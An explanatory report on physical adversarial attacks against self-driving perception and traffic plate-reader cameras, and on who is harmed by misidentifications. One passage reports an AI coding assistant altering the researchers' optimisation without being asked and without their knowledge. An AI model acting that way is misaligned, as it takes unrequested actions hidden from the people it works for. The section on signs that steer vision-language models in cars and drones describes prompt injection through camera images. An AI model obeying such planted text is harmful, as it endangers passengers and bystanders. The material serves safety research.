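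Two cameras mounted side by side (a stereo camera) can calculate distance instead of guessing it. The same point appears at slightly different positions in the left and right images, and the shift is larger for near objects. If *B* is the distance between the cameras, *f* their focal length in pixels and *d* the shift in pixels, then:

distance = f × B / d

The difficulty is to find the same point in both images. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes the standard method. For a pixel *x* in the left image, the software tries many shifts, calculates a matching cost *C*(*x*, *d*) for each, and keeps the shift with the lowest cost. On most surfaces one shift is clearly the best. But if the surface carries a pattern that repeats every *s* pixels, several shifts fit about equally well:

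C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n × s) for every whole number n

Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An obstacle 20 metres away then has a shift of 15 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the image, shifts of 10 and 20 pixels match just as well, which would put the obstacle at 30 or 15 metres. Image noise or a slight difference between the lenses may determine which of the three distances the software picks.

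Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models for this weakness and found it in all of them. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers ran tests in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled facility. The September 2026 announcement does not give success rates or the size of the error, so it establishes that the weakness is widespread but not how reliably an attacker could use it. The researchers will present the study in November.

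Other work suggests that repeated patterns don't easily fool stereo models. When *DepthVanish* put a simple repeated pattern on a small patch, the model estimated a distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres. This is probably because modern stereo models also use the area around the patch, where the match is unambiguous. But the University of Florida team found that a small pattern in the right place can be enough. Both findings can be true because the outcome depends on the model, the spacing of the pattern and its size in the image. Still, the *DepthVanish* result is evidence that not every striped shirt will confuse a car.

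Spacing in the image also changes as the car approaches, so a pattern that works at 20 metres may fail at 10. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) therefore tested patches with moving cameras. A ground robot with cameras mounted as high as a typical SUV's drove from 10 metres to 2 metres away from the patch, recording about 144 pairs of images per run. The robot only collected images, so the experiment tested the depth models but not how a vehicle would react to their output. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) instead covers a whole car in a texture that makes it blend into the background for a stereo model.

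An attacker can also make the software calculate a distance to an object that does not exist. *DoubleStar* (2022) used lens flare for this, the bright spots that a strong light produces inside a lens. The error occurs if the software matches the flare in one camera with the flare in the other. The attack works at long range and targets obstacle avoidance in both drones and vehicles.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the Florida research, points out that fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attack. The stereo weakness therefore matters more for road safety than a pattern that only a specialist can produce.

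### A film over the sensor

Most attacks alter the scene, but an attacker can also tamper with a self-driving car's sensors, which are within reach on the outside of the car. In August 2026, Calipari, Kühr and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich presented "perspective-shift attacks", which work on both lidar and cameras. Laskov (2026) explains in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker sticks a particular tape over the sensor, and implies that car owners rarely check for it. The work won a best-paper award, according to the publication list in TUM's *M.Sc. Marco Calipari*.

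Unlike opaque tape, such a film leaves the sensor with a plausible picture in which objects are in the wrong place. If a film bent the light by 2 degrees (an illustrative figure, not one from the Munich tests), an object 30 metres away would appear about 1 metre to the side of its true position. That is enough to make a parked car appear to be in the lane, or a pedestrian appear to be out of it. If the film covers only one sensor, its readings should conflict with those of the others.

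Laskov's summary contains no success rates, and the attacker has to get to the car beforehand. But the film travels with the car and affects every scene, whereas a patch on a road sign works for only a few seconds. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder version, in which damage to the camera lens shifts the estimated depth. Like the striped fence, a scratch can also happen by accident.

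### Signs that give orders

Some experimental cars and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text or actions. Developers hope that such models will use common sense to handle rare situations, such as a worker at a roadworks holding up a handwritten sign. But a model that can follow a helpful sign can also follow a malicious one. The model receives both the developer's instructions and the words in the camera image as input, and nothing reliably marks the words in the image as part of the scene rather than as instructions.

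In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how effectively an attacker could use signs with words on them to control a model's commands. They treated two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5, as black boxes. Another language model suggested short phrases, and the researchers searched for the combination of words and colours that most often produced the command they wanted. They optimised each sign over a set of images because an attacker doesn't know exactly what the camera will see.

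The driving test used DriveLM, a system that prompts the model with a series of questions about six camera images and then chooses an action. The researchers digitally added the signs to street scenes from a public dataset, and the attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 81.8% of cases. In the second test, a drone had to choose the safer of two rooftops for an emergency landing. A sign on the dangerous roof led it to choose that one in 72.8% of simulated images (an earlier version of the paper gave 68.1%). In a third test, a sign on a decoy car made a drone's model mistake it for the police car it was looking for in 92% of cases.

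Burbano and colleagues also tried the driving and landing signs on images they had not used to design them. They also printed signs for a small robot car in a corridor. Another robot blocked the car's path, so the right command was to stop.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, new dataset images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
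| Drone landing, new simulated images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Robot car, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, printed sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show how often the model gave the dangerous command anyway. InternVL did so a third of the time in the driving test, so the sign added only 18 percentage points, and the model seems unfit to drive with or without an attacker. GPT-4o gave the dangerous command much less often than InternVL when there was no sign, but much more often when there was one. Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o reads text better. If they are right, more capable models will not necessarily be safer against this attack.

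In its explanations, GPT-4o described the robot in front, noted that the car could collide if it moved forward, read the sign and concluded that it was safe to proceed. Ordinary adversarial attacks typically cause recognition errors, but here the model recognised everything correctly and still chose the wrong action, so a better detector would not have helped.

Crude signs often fail to deceive the model. In one street scene, DriveLM kept braking for pedestrians when an attacker held up a plain sign, but went ahead once the researchers changed the sign's colours and left its text the same. Bystanders can also read these signs, although the attack worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English too, which they might not understand.

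It is unclear how much this matters for cars on the road. The driving and robot tests scored the model's commands for individual images, which is model-level success. For the drone, the researchers also simulated whole flights. The drone always landed on the safe roof without the sign, and landed on the hazardous one in 92% of flights with it. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, nobody tested a production car, and a car with separate emergency braking might stop for the obstacle regardless of the language model's command.

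### From a wrong perception to a collision

In a full self-driving system, a tracker links detections over time, other software predicts where each object is going, and a planner decides whether to brake. An error can cause a collision only if it gets through all these steps and lasts until the car can no longer stop.

The stopping distance has two parts. If *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration, then:

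stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and strong braking at 7 metres per second squared, would need 20.7 metres to stop. It would travel 6.9 metres before the brakes act and 13.8 metres while braking. If the car would normally recognise a pedestrian standing in the lane from 60 metres away, the attack has to hide her for the first 39.3 metres of the approach, or 2.8 seconds. At 30 frames per second, that is about 85 frames in a row.

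| The car first recognises the pedestrian at | Time she was hidden | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.2 s | stops 9 m before her |
| 20 m | 2.9 s | hits her at 11 km/h |
| 15 m | 3.2 s | hits her at 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 3.6 s | hits her at 44 km/h |

As with sign memory, a short gap in the attack can be enough to defeat it. If the attack fails for a moment when the pedestrian is 40 metres away, the car has ample room to stop, and the tracking stage can keep her in memory even if the detector misses her again.

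The attack can be much shorter, though. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead, the car has only 4.3 metres to spare, and hiding her for 0.3 seconds is enough to cause a collision. Higher speeds also help the attacker. At 110 km/h the same car needs 82 metres to stop, so if it normally recognises an obstacle at 150 metres, the attack has to last 2.2 seconds instead of 2.8.

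Overestimating the distance to an obstacle reduces the margin by delaying braking. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in one second, so if its estimate is 14 metres too long, it will start to brake a second late unless the estimate improves on the way. In the example with the standing pedestrian, this would do no harm if the car started braking 39 metres before it had to, but many cars brake later and more gently than that to keep passengers comfortable.

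The danger of an invented obstacle, like that of a false stop sign, is a rear-end collision. If the car brakes to a standstill and the driver behind brakes equally hard, both cars cover the same braking distance, so the driver behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance she travels before she starts braking. At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 21 metres. A driver following one second behind has only 14 metres and will hit the car in front. A brief false alarm may cause only a jolt, as with the Tesla that slowed by 4 mph.

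If one sensor is deceived, another may contradict it. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that earlier attacks with false lidar points could not disrupt systems that combine lidar with a camera. But a camera cannot tell exactly how far away an object is, only that it lies somewhere in a cone of space in front of the lens. The researchers placed false points inside the cone of a real object, so that the camera image seemed to confirm them, and this attack deceived combined systems. *SoK* shows a related weakness in a simulation that pairs infrared light with false lidar points. An attacker would have to coordinate the two and keep them aligned with a moving car, which is much harder than putting up a poster.

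### What the crash record shows

Self-driving cars have crashed because of perception failures without any attacker. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver was not watching the road. Having lidar and radar as well as cameras did not prevent the crash, because the error arose in the software that interpreted their data. An attack that only made the classification keep changing could in principle have had the same effect on that software.

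Less serious failures have continued, also without any tampering. In 2025 Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

Deliberate interference with robotaxis has been much simpler than anything in the research papers. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco placed traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, and the cars stayed where they were. The protesters did not need optimisation or any knowledge of the software.

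If attacks were frequent and harmful, some would probably have come to light by now, because so many vehicles could be targets. Waymo alone reported more than 14 million trips for 2025, and driver assistance is far more common than self-driving cars. By the end of 2023, the 20 carmakers in a voluntary US agreement had fitted automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new light vehicles. Isolated attacks might have gone unnoticed. Investigators could find a sticker or a piece of tape at the scene if they thought to look for it, but a projected image or a laser leaves nothing behind. A car that brakes for no visible reason also looks much the same whether the cause was an attacker or a striped fence.

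## Can a traffic camera be made to miss or misread a number plate?

Researchers have used printed borders, spots of light and digital plates to make plate readers miss or misread number plates that people could easily read. Nearly all of this work targeted software that anyone can download. The most widely reported test on a commercial camera used a whole car wrapped in a pattern, and reports differ on how well the wrap worked.

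### From the trigger to the database

A sensor in or beside the road triggers some plate-reading cameras when it detects a vehicle, while others film continuously and use software to look for vehicles. A detector then finds the plate, and a second model reads the cropped image. Older readers split the plate into single characters and classify them one at a time, as Zha, Meng and colleagues explain in *RoLMA* (2019). Newer ones use a neural network to read the whole sequence at once.

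For each position on the plate, the model typically assigns a probability to every possible character, and the reader outputs the most probable one. It also gives the whole reading a confidence score. Suppose this score is the product of the probabilities of the seven chosen characters. If each is 0.96, the score is 0.75. If six are 0.99 and one is 0.5, the score is 0.47, so one doubtful character can sharply lower the score of the whole reading. The operator sets a threshold, and the software discards any reading below it or passes the picture to a person. The software looks up readings above the threshold in a database, which may contain registered owners, toll accounts or cars that the police are looking for.

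An attacker can interfere at several points. If the detector misses the vehicle or the plate, the system has no plate to read. If the detector draws its box in the wrong place, the model that reads the characters receives a badly cropped image. A single misread character prevents an exact match in the database, though some systems also search for near matches.

Lowering the plate reader's confidence can backfire, because an uncertain reading may be sent to a person, who will read the plate correctly. Zha and colleagues therefore designed their attack to produce wrong readings with a confidence of at least 0.75. They also note that a number in an invalid format may prompt a manual check.

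### Speed, red-light and toll cameras

Enforcement cameras are traffic cameras whose records can lead to a fine, a toll charge or a police stop. Some depend on image recognition much more than others. The table shows typical designs, but individual products vary.

| Camera | What makes it record a car | What the plate number is for |
|---|---|---|
| Speed camera at one point | Radar, a laser or a road sensor measures a speed above the limit | Finding the owner |
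| Average-speed camera | The plate reader itself, at two points along the road | Linking the two records, then finding the owner |
| Red-light camera | A sensor registers a car crossing the stop line on red | Finding the owner |
| Toll camera | A sensor registers a passing vehicle | Charging an account, often only if the car has no electronic tag |
| Police or neighbourhood plate reader | Motion, or software that detects a vehicle | Logging the car and comparing it with a list |

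A printed pattern cannot change what a radar or a wire loop under the road measures, so a speed or red-light camera still takes its picture. If the software fails to read the plate, a person can still read it and type in the number. The attack therefore protects a speeding driver only if nobody looks at the picture, and many authorities have a person review it before they send out a fine.

An average-speed system is more exposed because it calculates speed from two plate readings. If the cameras are 2 km apart and read the same number 60 seconds apart, the car averaged 120 km/h. If either camera misreads the number, the system cannot match the two readings to calculate a speed. If an attack cuts the share of plates each camera reads correctly from 90% to 45%, and the two readings are independent, the chance of both being right falls from 81% to about 20%. Shifting the offence to another car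 is much harder, because both cameras would have to output the same wrong number.

Cameras that use software to decide whether a vehicle is present are the most exposed to a hiding attack. If the software detects nothing, the system may not store a record.

Many plate readers use infrared light, which makes the attacker's task harder. They have infrared lamps next to the lens, whose flash drivers do not notice, and a filter that blocks most visible light. Number plates in many countries are retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source, so they stand out brightly to these cameras by day and by night. Inks that differ in colour can look the same in infrared, and ordinary paper does not send the light back as the plate does. A pattern designed on colour photographs may therefore look quite different to such a camera, or not appear at all.

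### A printed border around the plate

Kalidasu and Ganapathy tested what an attacker with little money and little technical knowledge could do. They made a white-box attack on fast-alpr, a free plate reader. They took 300 photographs of one car in various places and at various times of day, spent a few hours marking the corners of the plate in them, and used 240 of them to design a border for the plate. They spent less than $100, about half of it at a print shop. They mounted the border behind the plate so that it didn't cover any of the plate, which they argue makes it legal in Texas.

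Commercial AI assistants, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote all the code. They also suggested the two techniques that the researchers regard as their main methodological contributions, both already well known elsewhere in computer vision. Without either technique the attack worked far less well. One assistant also adjusted the optimisation without being asked and without the researchers' knowledge. The experiment had no comparison group working without AI, so it does not measure how much the assistants helped, but it suggests that writing the software is no longer much of an obstacle.

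Kalidasu and Ganapathy designed one border for disruption and another for impersonation. They photographed the car with each border and with none, from a grid of positions up to 15 metres behind it and 6 metres to either side. They did this in full sunlight, at dusk, at night under dim street lamps, and at night with a camera flash. They also used a drone to take pictures in sunlight from heights of 0.5 to 3.5 metres. For comparison, they digitally added the borders to 358 photographs of the car with no border.

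| Result | Disruption border | Impersonation border |
|---|---|---|
| Change in correct readings, all physical tests | −49.2% | −39.8% |
| Change in correct readings, full sunlight | −60.0% | – |
| Reader output the chosen number, all physical tests | – | 13.8% |
| Reader output the chosen number, dusk | – | 17.8% |
| Change in correct readings, border added digitally | −72.5% | −56.7% |
| Reader output the chosen number, border added digitally | – | 15.9% |

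The changes in correct readings are relative to the same reader without a border. If it normally read 80% of plates correctly, a reduction of 49.2% would leave about 41%, so it would still often read the plate of a car with the disruption border correctly. Viewing angle made little difference. Distance mattered more, mainly because the reader is less accurate at long range even without a border.

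The researchers scored single photographs, so this is model-level success. A camera watching a road usually captures several frames of each car. If the system reads each frame correctly 41% of the time, five independent frames would contain at least one correct reading 93% of the time. A simple vote would often pick out the correct reading, because the wrong ones tend to differ from one another. The impersonation border, however, pushes the system towards the same wrong number each time. Even then, a system that is 80% accurate without the border would output the real number in about 48% of frames and the attacker's chosen number in about 14%, so a vote should usually pick the real one. As with road signs, though, neighbouring frames are not independent, so a vote helps less than these figures imply if all the frames come from conditions that suit the attacker.

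The chosen number differed from the real one in only two characters, and the plate reader misread both as intended in 13.8% of photographs. If the two misreadings were independent and equally likely, each would happen about 37% of the time. At that rate, seven changed characters would all be misread as intended in only about 0.1% of photographs. This is a rough estimate, because the characters are not really independent, but it suggests that an attacker could probably impersonate only cars whose numbers resemble his own.

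The disruption border helped the plate reader in photographs taken at night with a flash. Correct readings rose by 35%, missed plates fell by 44.3% and misreadings fell by 22%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the plate reflected the flash so strongly that its characters were easy to read once the detector had found it. The difficult part was finding the plate, and they had designed the border to make the detector draw a box around it. They regard the reversal as a weakness of this particular print that an attacker could overcome. Still, a camera with its own lamps produces an image more like the flash photographs than those taken in sunlight. The researchers leave tests of infrared cameras to future work.

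Their comparison with earlier attacks on plate readers omits *GRAPHITE* (2020), which had already tested printed plate holders on two cars in more than 700 photographs and found that they also worked in the physical world. The newer study adds a range of lighting conditions, an attack on detection and reading at once, and the use of AI assistants.

### Spots of light and digital plates

Zha and colleagues had used light instead of print. They calculated where spots of light on a plate would mislead HyperLPR, an open-source plate reader from China, again with full knowledge of the model. In digital tests on 2,000 plate images, the spots caused a misreading in 97.3% of cases. When the researchers specified which character should change and into what, the success rate was 89.2%. Random spots caused a misreading in only 1.9% of images, which rules out the explanation that any light on the plate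 would have had the same effect.

For the physical test, the researchers lit the plate of one parked car and filmed it for two minutes from 2 to 3 metres away. They discarded 678 of 1,600 frames as blurred, and HyperLPR misread 843 of the remaining 922, or 91.4%. In a survey, 101 people looked at plates with digitally added spots and read them correctly 93.6% of the time. Those who noticed the spots mostly took them for ordinary light.

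The light attack's 91.4% is hardly comparable with the printed border's much weaker results, because the tests were so different. The border was tested at up to 15 metres and in four kinds of light, including one that the researchers expected to defeat it. The light attack changed a single character, from about as far away as a camera might be from a car waiting at a car-park barrier, and Zha and colleagues name parking as one of their scenarios. We can't infer much from this test about a camera above a motorway, which would probably record little of the spots anyway if it filters out visible light.

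Both attacks required full access to the model. Of six earlier attacks listed by Kalidasu and Ganapathy, only *Spot Evasion Attacks* (2019) is black-box, meaning it did not need that access. Its 93.3% success rate comes from digital images, with no physical test.

Purnekar (2026) tested an attack that altered a plate's appearance so that a detector would miss it, while the number remained readable. It succeeded every time in digital tests on Italian plates, but only 63% to 65% of the time when the altered plates were printed, mounted on a vehicle and photographed, even though the design process had simulated printing and photography. The target was again one laboratory model.

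Digital number plates avoid the printing problem. They have a low-power screen, like an e-reader's, in place of stamped metal, and some drivers and fleet operators already use them. In August 2026, Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues presented *CIAplates*, an attack that displays an adversarial pattern on less than 6.2% of the plate's area. The researchers tested several ways of generating the pattern, both on a test bed and in real-world conditions. They report successful attacks on OpenALPR, the commercial plate-reading software Plate Recognizer, and Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model that can also read plates. This is stronger evidence about commercial readers than the work on fast-alpr or HyperLPR, but the tests were of software, not a complete camera system with its own lamps, trigger and checks. The researchers also found that countermeasures were practical.

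A screen can show the pattern for a few seconds and then return to normal, so a police officer who later stops the car might find nothing wrong. But anyone who controls the screen could display a different number instead. The security company IOActive had already demonstrated a way to hack a popular brand of digital plate, according to Popular Science's *Researchers hack digital license plates, demonstrating way to evade tolls and cops*. A false number would deceive people as well as machines, without any knowledge of how the plate reader works. The advantage of the adversarial pattern is that a person driving behind the car still sees the correct number and has less reason to be suspicious.

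### A car wrapped in a pattern

A car may still be traceable if a camera misreads its plate. Flock Safety, which says its cameras serve more than 5,000 American communities, also records a vehicle's make, model, colour, damage, roof racks and stickers. Bill Swearingen, a security specialist who runs a project called noRecognition, therefore targeted an earlier step, in which the software detects whether there is a vehicle in the picture.

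In August 2026 Swearingen and Donut Media, a YouTube channel about cars, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. The camera recorded the Yaris, but its software reportedly did not classify it as a car. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern to confuse Flock cameras* (2026) quoted Swearingen as saying, "We proved it was effective." Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* (2026) cautioned that this was a single test and that Donut Media had not yet released its video. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, added that nobody had independently audited the test or published the raw logs.

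In September, Carscoops described a Donut Media video with less impressive results. Without any wrap, the camera's software was more than 90% confident that the Yaris was a vehicle. With the pattern on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team also covered the windows, which left the driver unable to see out of them. Swearingen said that the camera saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%, but that figure does not come from Flock.

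The accounts differ partly because the August reports relied on Swearingen's own summary, whereas the September article describes each attempt, including those that failed. There may also have been only one test. Carscoops presents the video as a later experiment, but it features the same model of car and the same channel, and TechSpot had announced in August that a video of the Def Con test would follow. If it is the same test, both accounts could be accurate, with the wrap fooling the camera at one stage and the camera still detecting the wrapped car at another.

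The September account also does not show whether the pattern caused the final success. Windows are a prominent feature of a car, and covering them in plain vinyl might have lowered the confidence too. In its work on clothing, the project controls for this kind of effect. According to the blog post *DarkCogswell* (2026) on hamradio.my, it compares each patterned garment with a solid black one of the same size and counts only the difference. A plain wrap over the same bodywork and windows would have been the equivalent check for the car, but neither account mentions one.

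If the 75% threshold is correct, the wrap had to reduce the confidence by only about 15 percentage points, which is easier than making a detector miss the car. But it also has to keep the confidence low for as long as the car is in view, because one frame above the threshold may be enough to trigger the camera. The moments when the pattern had no effect therefore matter more than its average effect.

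Before the road test, Swearingen ran about 31 million tests in software. TechSpot reports that he produced patterns to defeat all 11 open-source models he tried, though not necessarily one pattern that defeats them all. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), he said that he had solved the problem of beating a single model but was still looking for one pattern that works across many. TechSpot links some of the 11 models to Flock's plate readers, while the blog hamradio.my lists only models that detect people or recognise faces. If the blog's list is right, the 31 million tests provide very little evidence about cars.

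Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns secret so that camera operators cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents anyone else from checking how well the patterns work. Schneier on Security's *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) says of adversarial clothing that "without serious testing, there is no reason to trust the technology," and the same applies to car wraps.

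### What is known about cameras in use

Most of the public evidence on cameras in use on roads comes from demonstrations without success rates. Besides the wrapped Yaris, Carscoops mentions a clear plate sticker by the journalist Benn Jordan that reportedly confused plate-reading software while people could still read the number. Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test their border on commercial readers or release their code, because they did not want to help anyone attack a real system.

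The researchers did test the border on a larger version of the detector they had designed it for. It lowered the smaller version's confidence by 20.5% on average and the larger version's by 14.2%, so the pattern transferred between two closely related models. A commercial plate reader may have a different design and different training images, and the researchers do not claim that the border would work on one, or even on another car. The road-sign attacks mostly failed on production cars, so this attack may also fail on commercial readers.

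But the models inside commercial cameras may not stay secret. Hamradio.my reports that noRecognition extracted a person detector from the firmware of commercial surveillance cameras and designed clothing patterns directly against it. In simulation, the detector missed the wearer in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. The blog is a weak source, and the figure concerns people rather than cars. If the extraction happened as described, an attacker who can buy a camera may also be able to mount a white-box attack on a plate reader, without relying on transfer from another model.

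An installed camera's vulnerability would not be hard to measure. A tester could drive the same car past it many times, by day and by night, with the pattern, with a plain border or wrap of the same size, and with neither, then compare the records the operator's system stored. Nobody appears to have published such a test for any speed, red-light or toll camera.

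## Who is harmed when a traffic camera records the wrong car?

When a plate reader outputs another car's number, the fine, the toll or the police go to somebody who was elsewhere, whereas a missed plate loses the authority a fine, a toll or a lead. Nobody appears to have documented an adversarial pattern that caused such a misidentification of a real driver. The wrongful stops and fines on record come from ordinary errors, such as confusing similar-looking characters, using outdated lists and officers failing to check. These cases still give a fair idea of how deliberate impersonation would affect its victim.

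Missed plates get less attention because nobody receives a letter about them. Police in Roseville, California, got no alert for some wanted vehicles linked to real crimes, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. A hiding attack would deliberately cause the same failure. Most of the harm falls on the authority, although the owner of a stolen car is also harmed if the police don't find it.

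### Stopped over one digit

Late on 30 March 2009, Denise Green drove her burgundy Lexus past a San Francisco police car with a license plate reader. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (9th Cir. 2014), the reader misread the 3 on her plate as a 7, and the resulting number was on a list of wanted vehicles.

San Francisco trained its officers to read the plate themselves and confirm that the number was wanted before making a stop. The officers in the camera car asked the dispatcher, who confirmed that the number was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck. But they did not check Green's plate themselves. The photograph was too blurred to read, and they already had a suspect in custody, so they passed the alert on by radio. A sergeant saw that the first three characters matched and followed Green. He stopped behind her at a red light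 but did not read the rest of the plate. At least four officers then pointed guns at her, and the sergeant handcuffed her while she was on her knees. Green said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. The sergeant admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate. The court did not decide whether the officers had broken the law, but held that a jury could find that they had.

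Similar stops have continued. In Española, New Mexico, a license plate reader misread a 2 as a 7, and police handcuffed a 12-year-old whose older sister was driving, according to a lawsuit cited in CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong*. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police mistook a family's Colorado plate for that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana and forced the mother and her family, including her six-year-old daughter, to lie face down on hot pavement. The city agreed to pay $1.9 million.

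The Institute for Justice, which represents residents in lawsuits over two cities' plate readers, searched media reports and court records and found at least 27 wrongful stops linked to plate readers since 2018 (*Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint*, 2026). In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at innocent people before noticing the mistake. In Toledo, Ohio, after a camera misread a 7 as a 2, officers also set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours. Machine errors caused only about a third of the 27 cases. In the rest, people had entered wrong data or misinterpreted correct data. The count leaves out cameras on police cars, and nobody keeps a complete record, so we don't know how often such stops happen.

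### The 32% claim

The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) audited alerts from August and September 2025. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate reader had matched the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of a stolen car. The website Futurism, quoted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*, divided 161 by the sum of the two counts and called the result, 32.3%, the cameras' error rate. Several news sites have reported that the audit found 32% of stolen-car alerts to be wrong, but the figure does not come from the audit.

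But the cameras had read those 161 plates correctly. The Inspector General says one cause is that a plate number can stay on the list after the police have recovered the car. The calculation also leaves out 4,575 alerts for which officers took no action or recorded none. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* attributed the 32% to Flock cameras, but the data came from Axon cameras inside police cars. The Inspector General warned that the data were neither complete nor accurate.

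The 161 alerts are still a serious finding, but the Inspector General did not say that every alert led to a stop. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* nevertheless reported that police stopped 161 innocent people. The police department replied that the errors generally came from other agencies or from owners who were late to clear a plate from the list. A more accurate camera would not have prevented these errors.

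### Why half of all alerts can be false

A large share of a plate reader's alerts can be false even if it rarely mistakes an innocent car for a wanted one, because wanted cars are so rare. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one car in 10,000 is wanted, and that the reader recognises every wanted car but misreads one innocent car in 10,000 as wanted. Among a million passing cars, it would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 100, so about half of its alerts would be false.

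More generally, let *p* be the share of cars that are wanted, *q* the chance that the reader takes an innocent car for a wanted one, and *r* the chance that it recognises a wanted car:

share of false alerts = (1 − p) × q / [ (1 − p) × q + p × r ]

If only one car in 100,000 is wanted and the other figures stay the same, the share of alerts that are false rises to 91%. Most misreadings trigger no alert because the wrong number is not on any list. Flock claims that its cameras capture 93 of every 100 plates accurately, according to the Institute for Justice. If they misread the other seven, and one in 700 of the wrong numbers was on a list, one in 10,000 cars would trigger a false alert, as in the example.

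More than half of the alerts from plate-reading cameras can be false. The Roseville Police Department published the results of 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or felonies, and 1,011 of them (71%) were misreadings. The 71% applies only to these alerts, although some reports gave the impression that the cameras misread 71% of all plates. The department says none of the misreadings led to a stop or an arrest, because its staff checked each alert first.

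### One impersonator, one victim

The harm from ordinary misreadings is spread over many drivers. In the example, most of the 100 false alerts would concern different people. When someone deliberately impersonates another driver's car, all the false records are attached to that one driver.

Suppose an attacker passes ten cameras a day and each takes one photograph. Suppose also that his pattern produces the victim's number 13.8% of the time, the rate Kalidasu and Ganapathy measured on an open-source reader. He would create about 41 false records a month. The cameras in Los Angeles made about 105 million readings a month in the period the Inspector General reviewed, so 41 more errors would not show up in any statistic. If the cameras enforced a daily charge and the photographs were independent, the victim would have at least one false record on 77% of days, or about 23 days a month.

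Number-plate cloning shows how victims are affected. Criminals steal or copy the plates of a similar car, so they don't need to mislead a machine. BNMA's *I got £8,500 in Ulez fines* (2026) includes a letter from a driver who received 77 penalty notices, about £110 each, from London's low-emission zone without ever having driven the car in London. Transport for London rejected the appeal, and bailiffs said they would visit. At £110 a notice, the 23 days in the example would cost the victim about £2,500 a month if nobody checked the photographs.

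Plate cloning is already common. Lawrence, a journalist whose own plates had been cloned, reported in the Daily Mail that Britain's vehicle licensing agency received 11,394 reports of cloning in 2025 but cautioned that some might be administrative errors. Victims usually find out only when the fines arrive, according to Avon and Somerset Police's *Report vehicle cloning*. Impersonating a car with an adversarial pattern would take far more skill and work less reliably, so most criminals have little reason to switch.

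A false record can also lead police to the wrong car without an alert, because investigators search stored readings for cars that were near a crime. In Richmond, Virginia, according to the Institute for Justice, police had a woman's car towed in July 2026 after an erroneous record placed it near a shooting. If investigators add a wrongly recorded car's plate number to a wanted list, the next alert will come from a correct reading of that car's plate. An officer who compares the plate with the list will find a match, and the original mistake will be visible only in the first photograph.

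A mistaken alert can cause several stops. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell's car twice in one week with guns drawn because an alert mistakenly linked it to a homicide. The Milwaukee police said a staff member had failed to clear the alert, as Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* reported.

### Who looks at the photograph?

An adversarial pattern leaves the attacker's real number readable to people, so anyone who reads the plate in the photograph can clear the victim. A photograph of a cloned plate, however, shows the victim's number and seems to confirm the accusation.

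| Check | Would it catch an adversarial impersonation? | Would it catch a cloned plate? | In a live police alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the plate in the photograph | Yes, if the picture is legible | No | Often required, sometimes skipped |
| A person compares make and colour with the registration | Only if the cars look different | Only if the cars look different | Possible, but officers may misinterpret a mismatch |
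| A dispatcher confirms that the number is wanted | No | No | Usually made |
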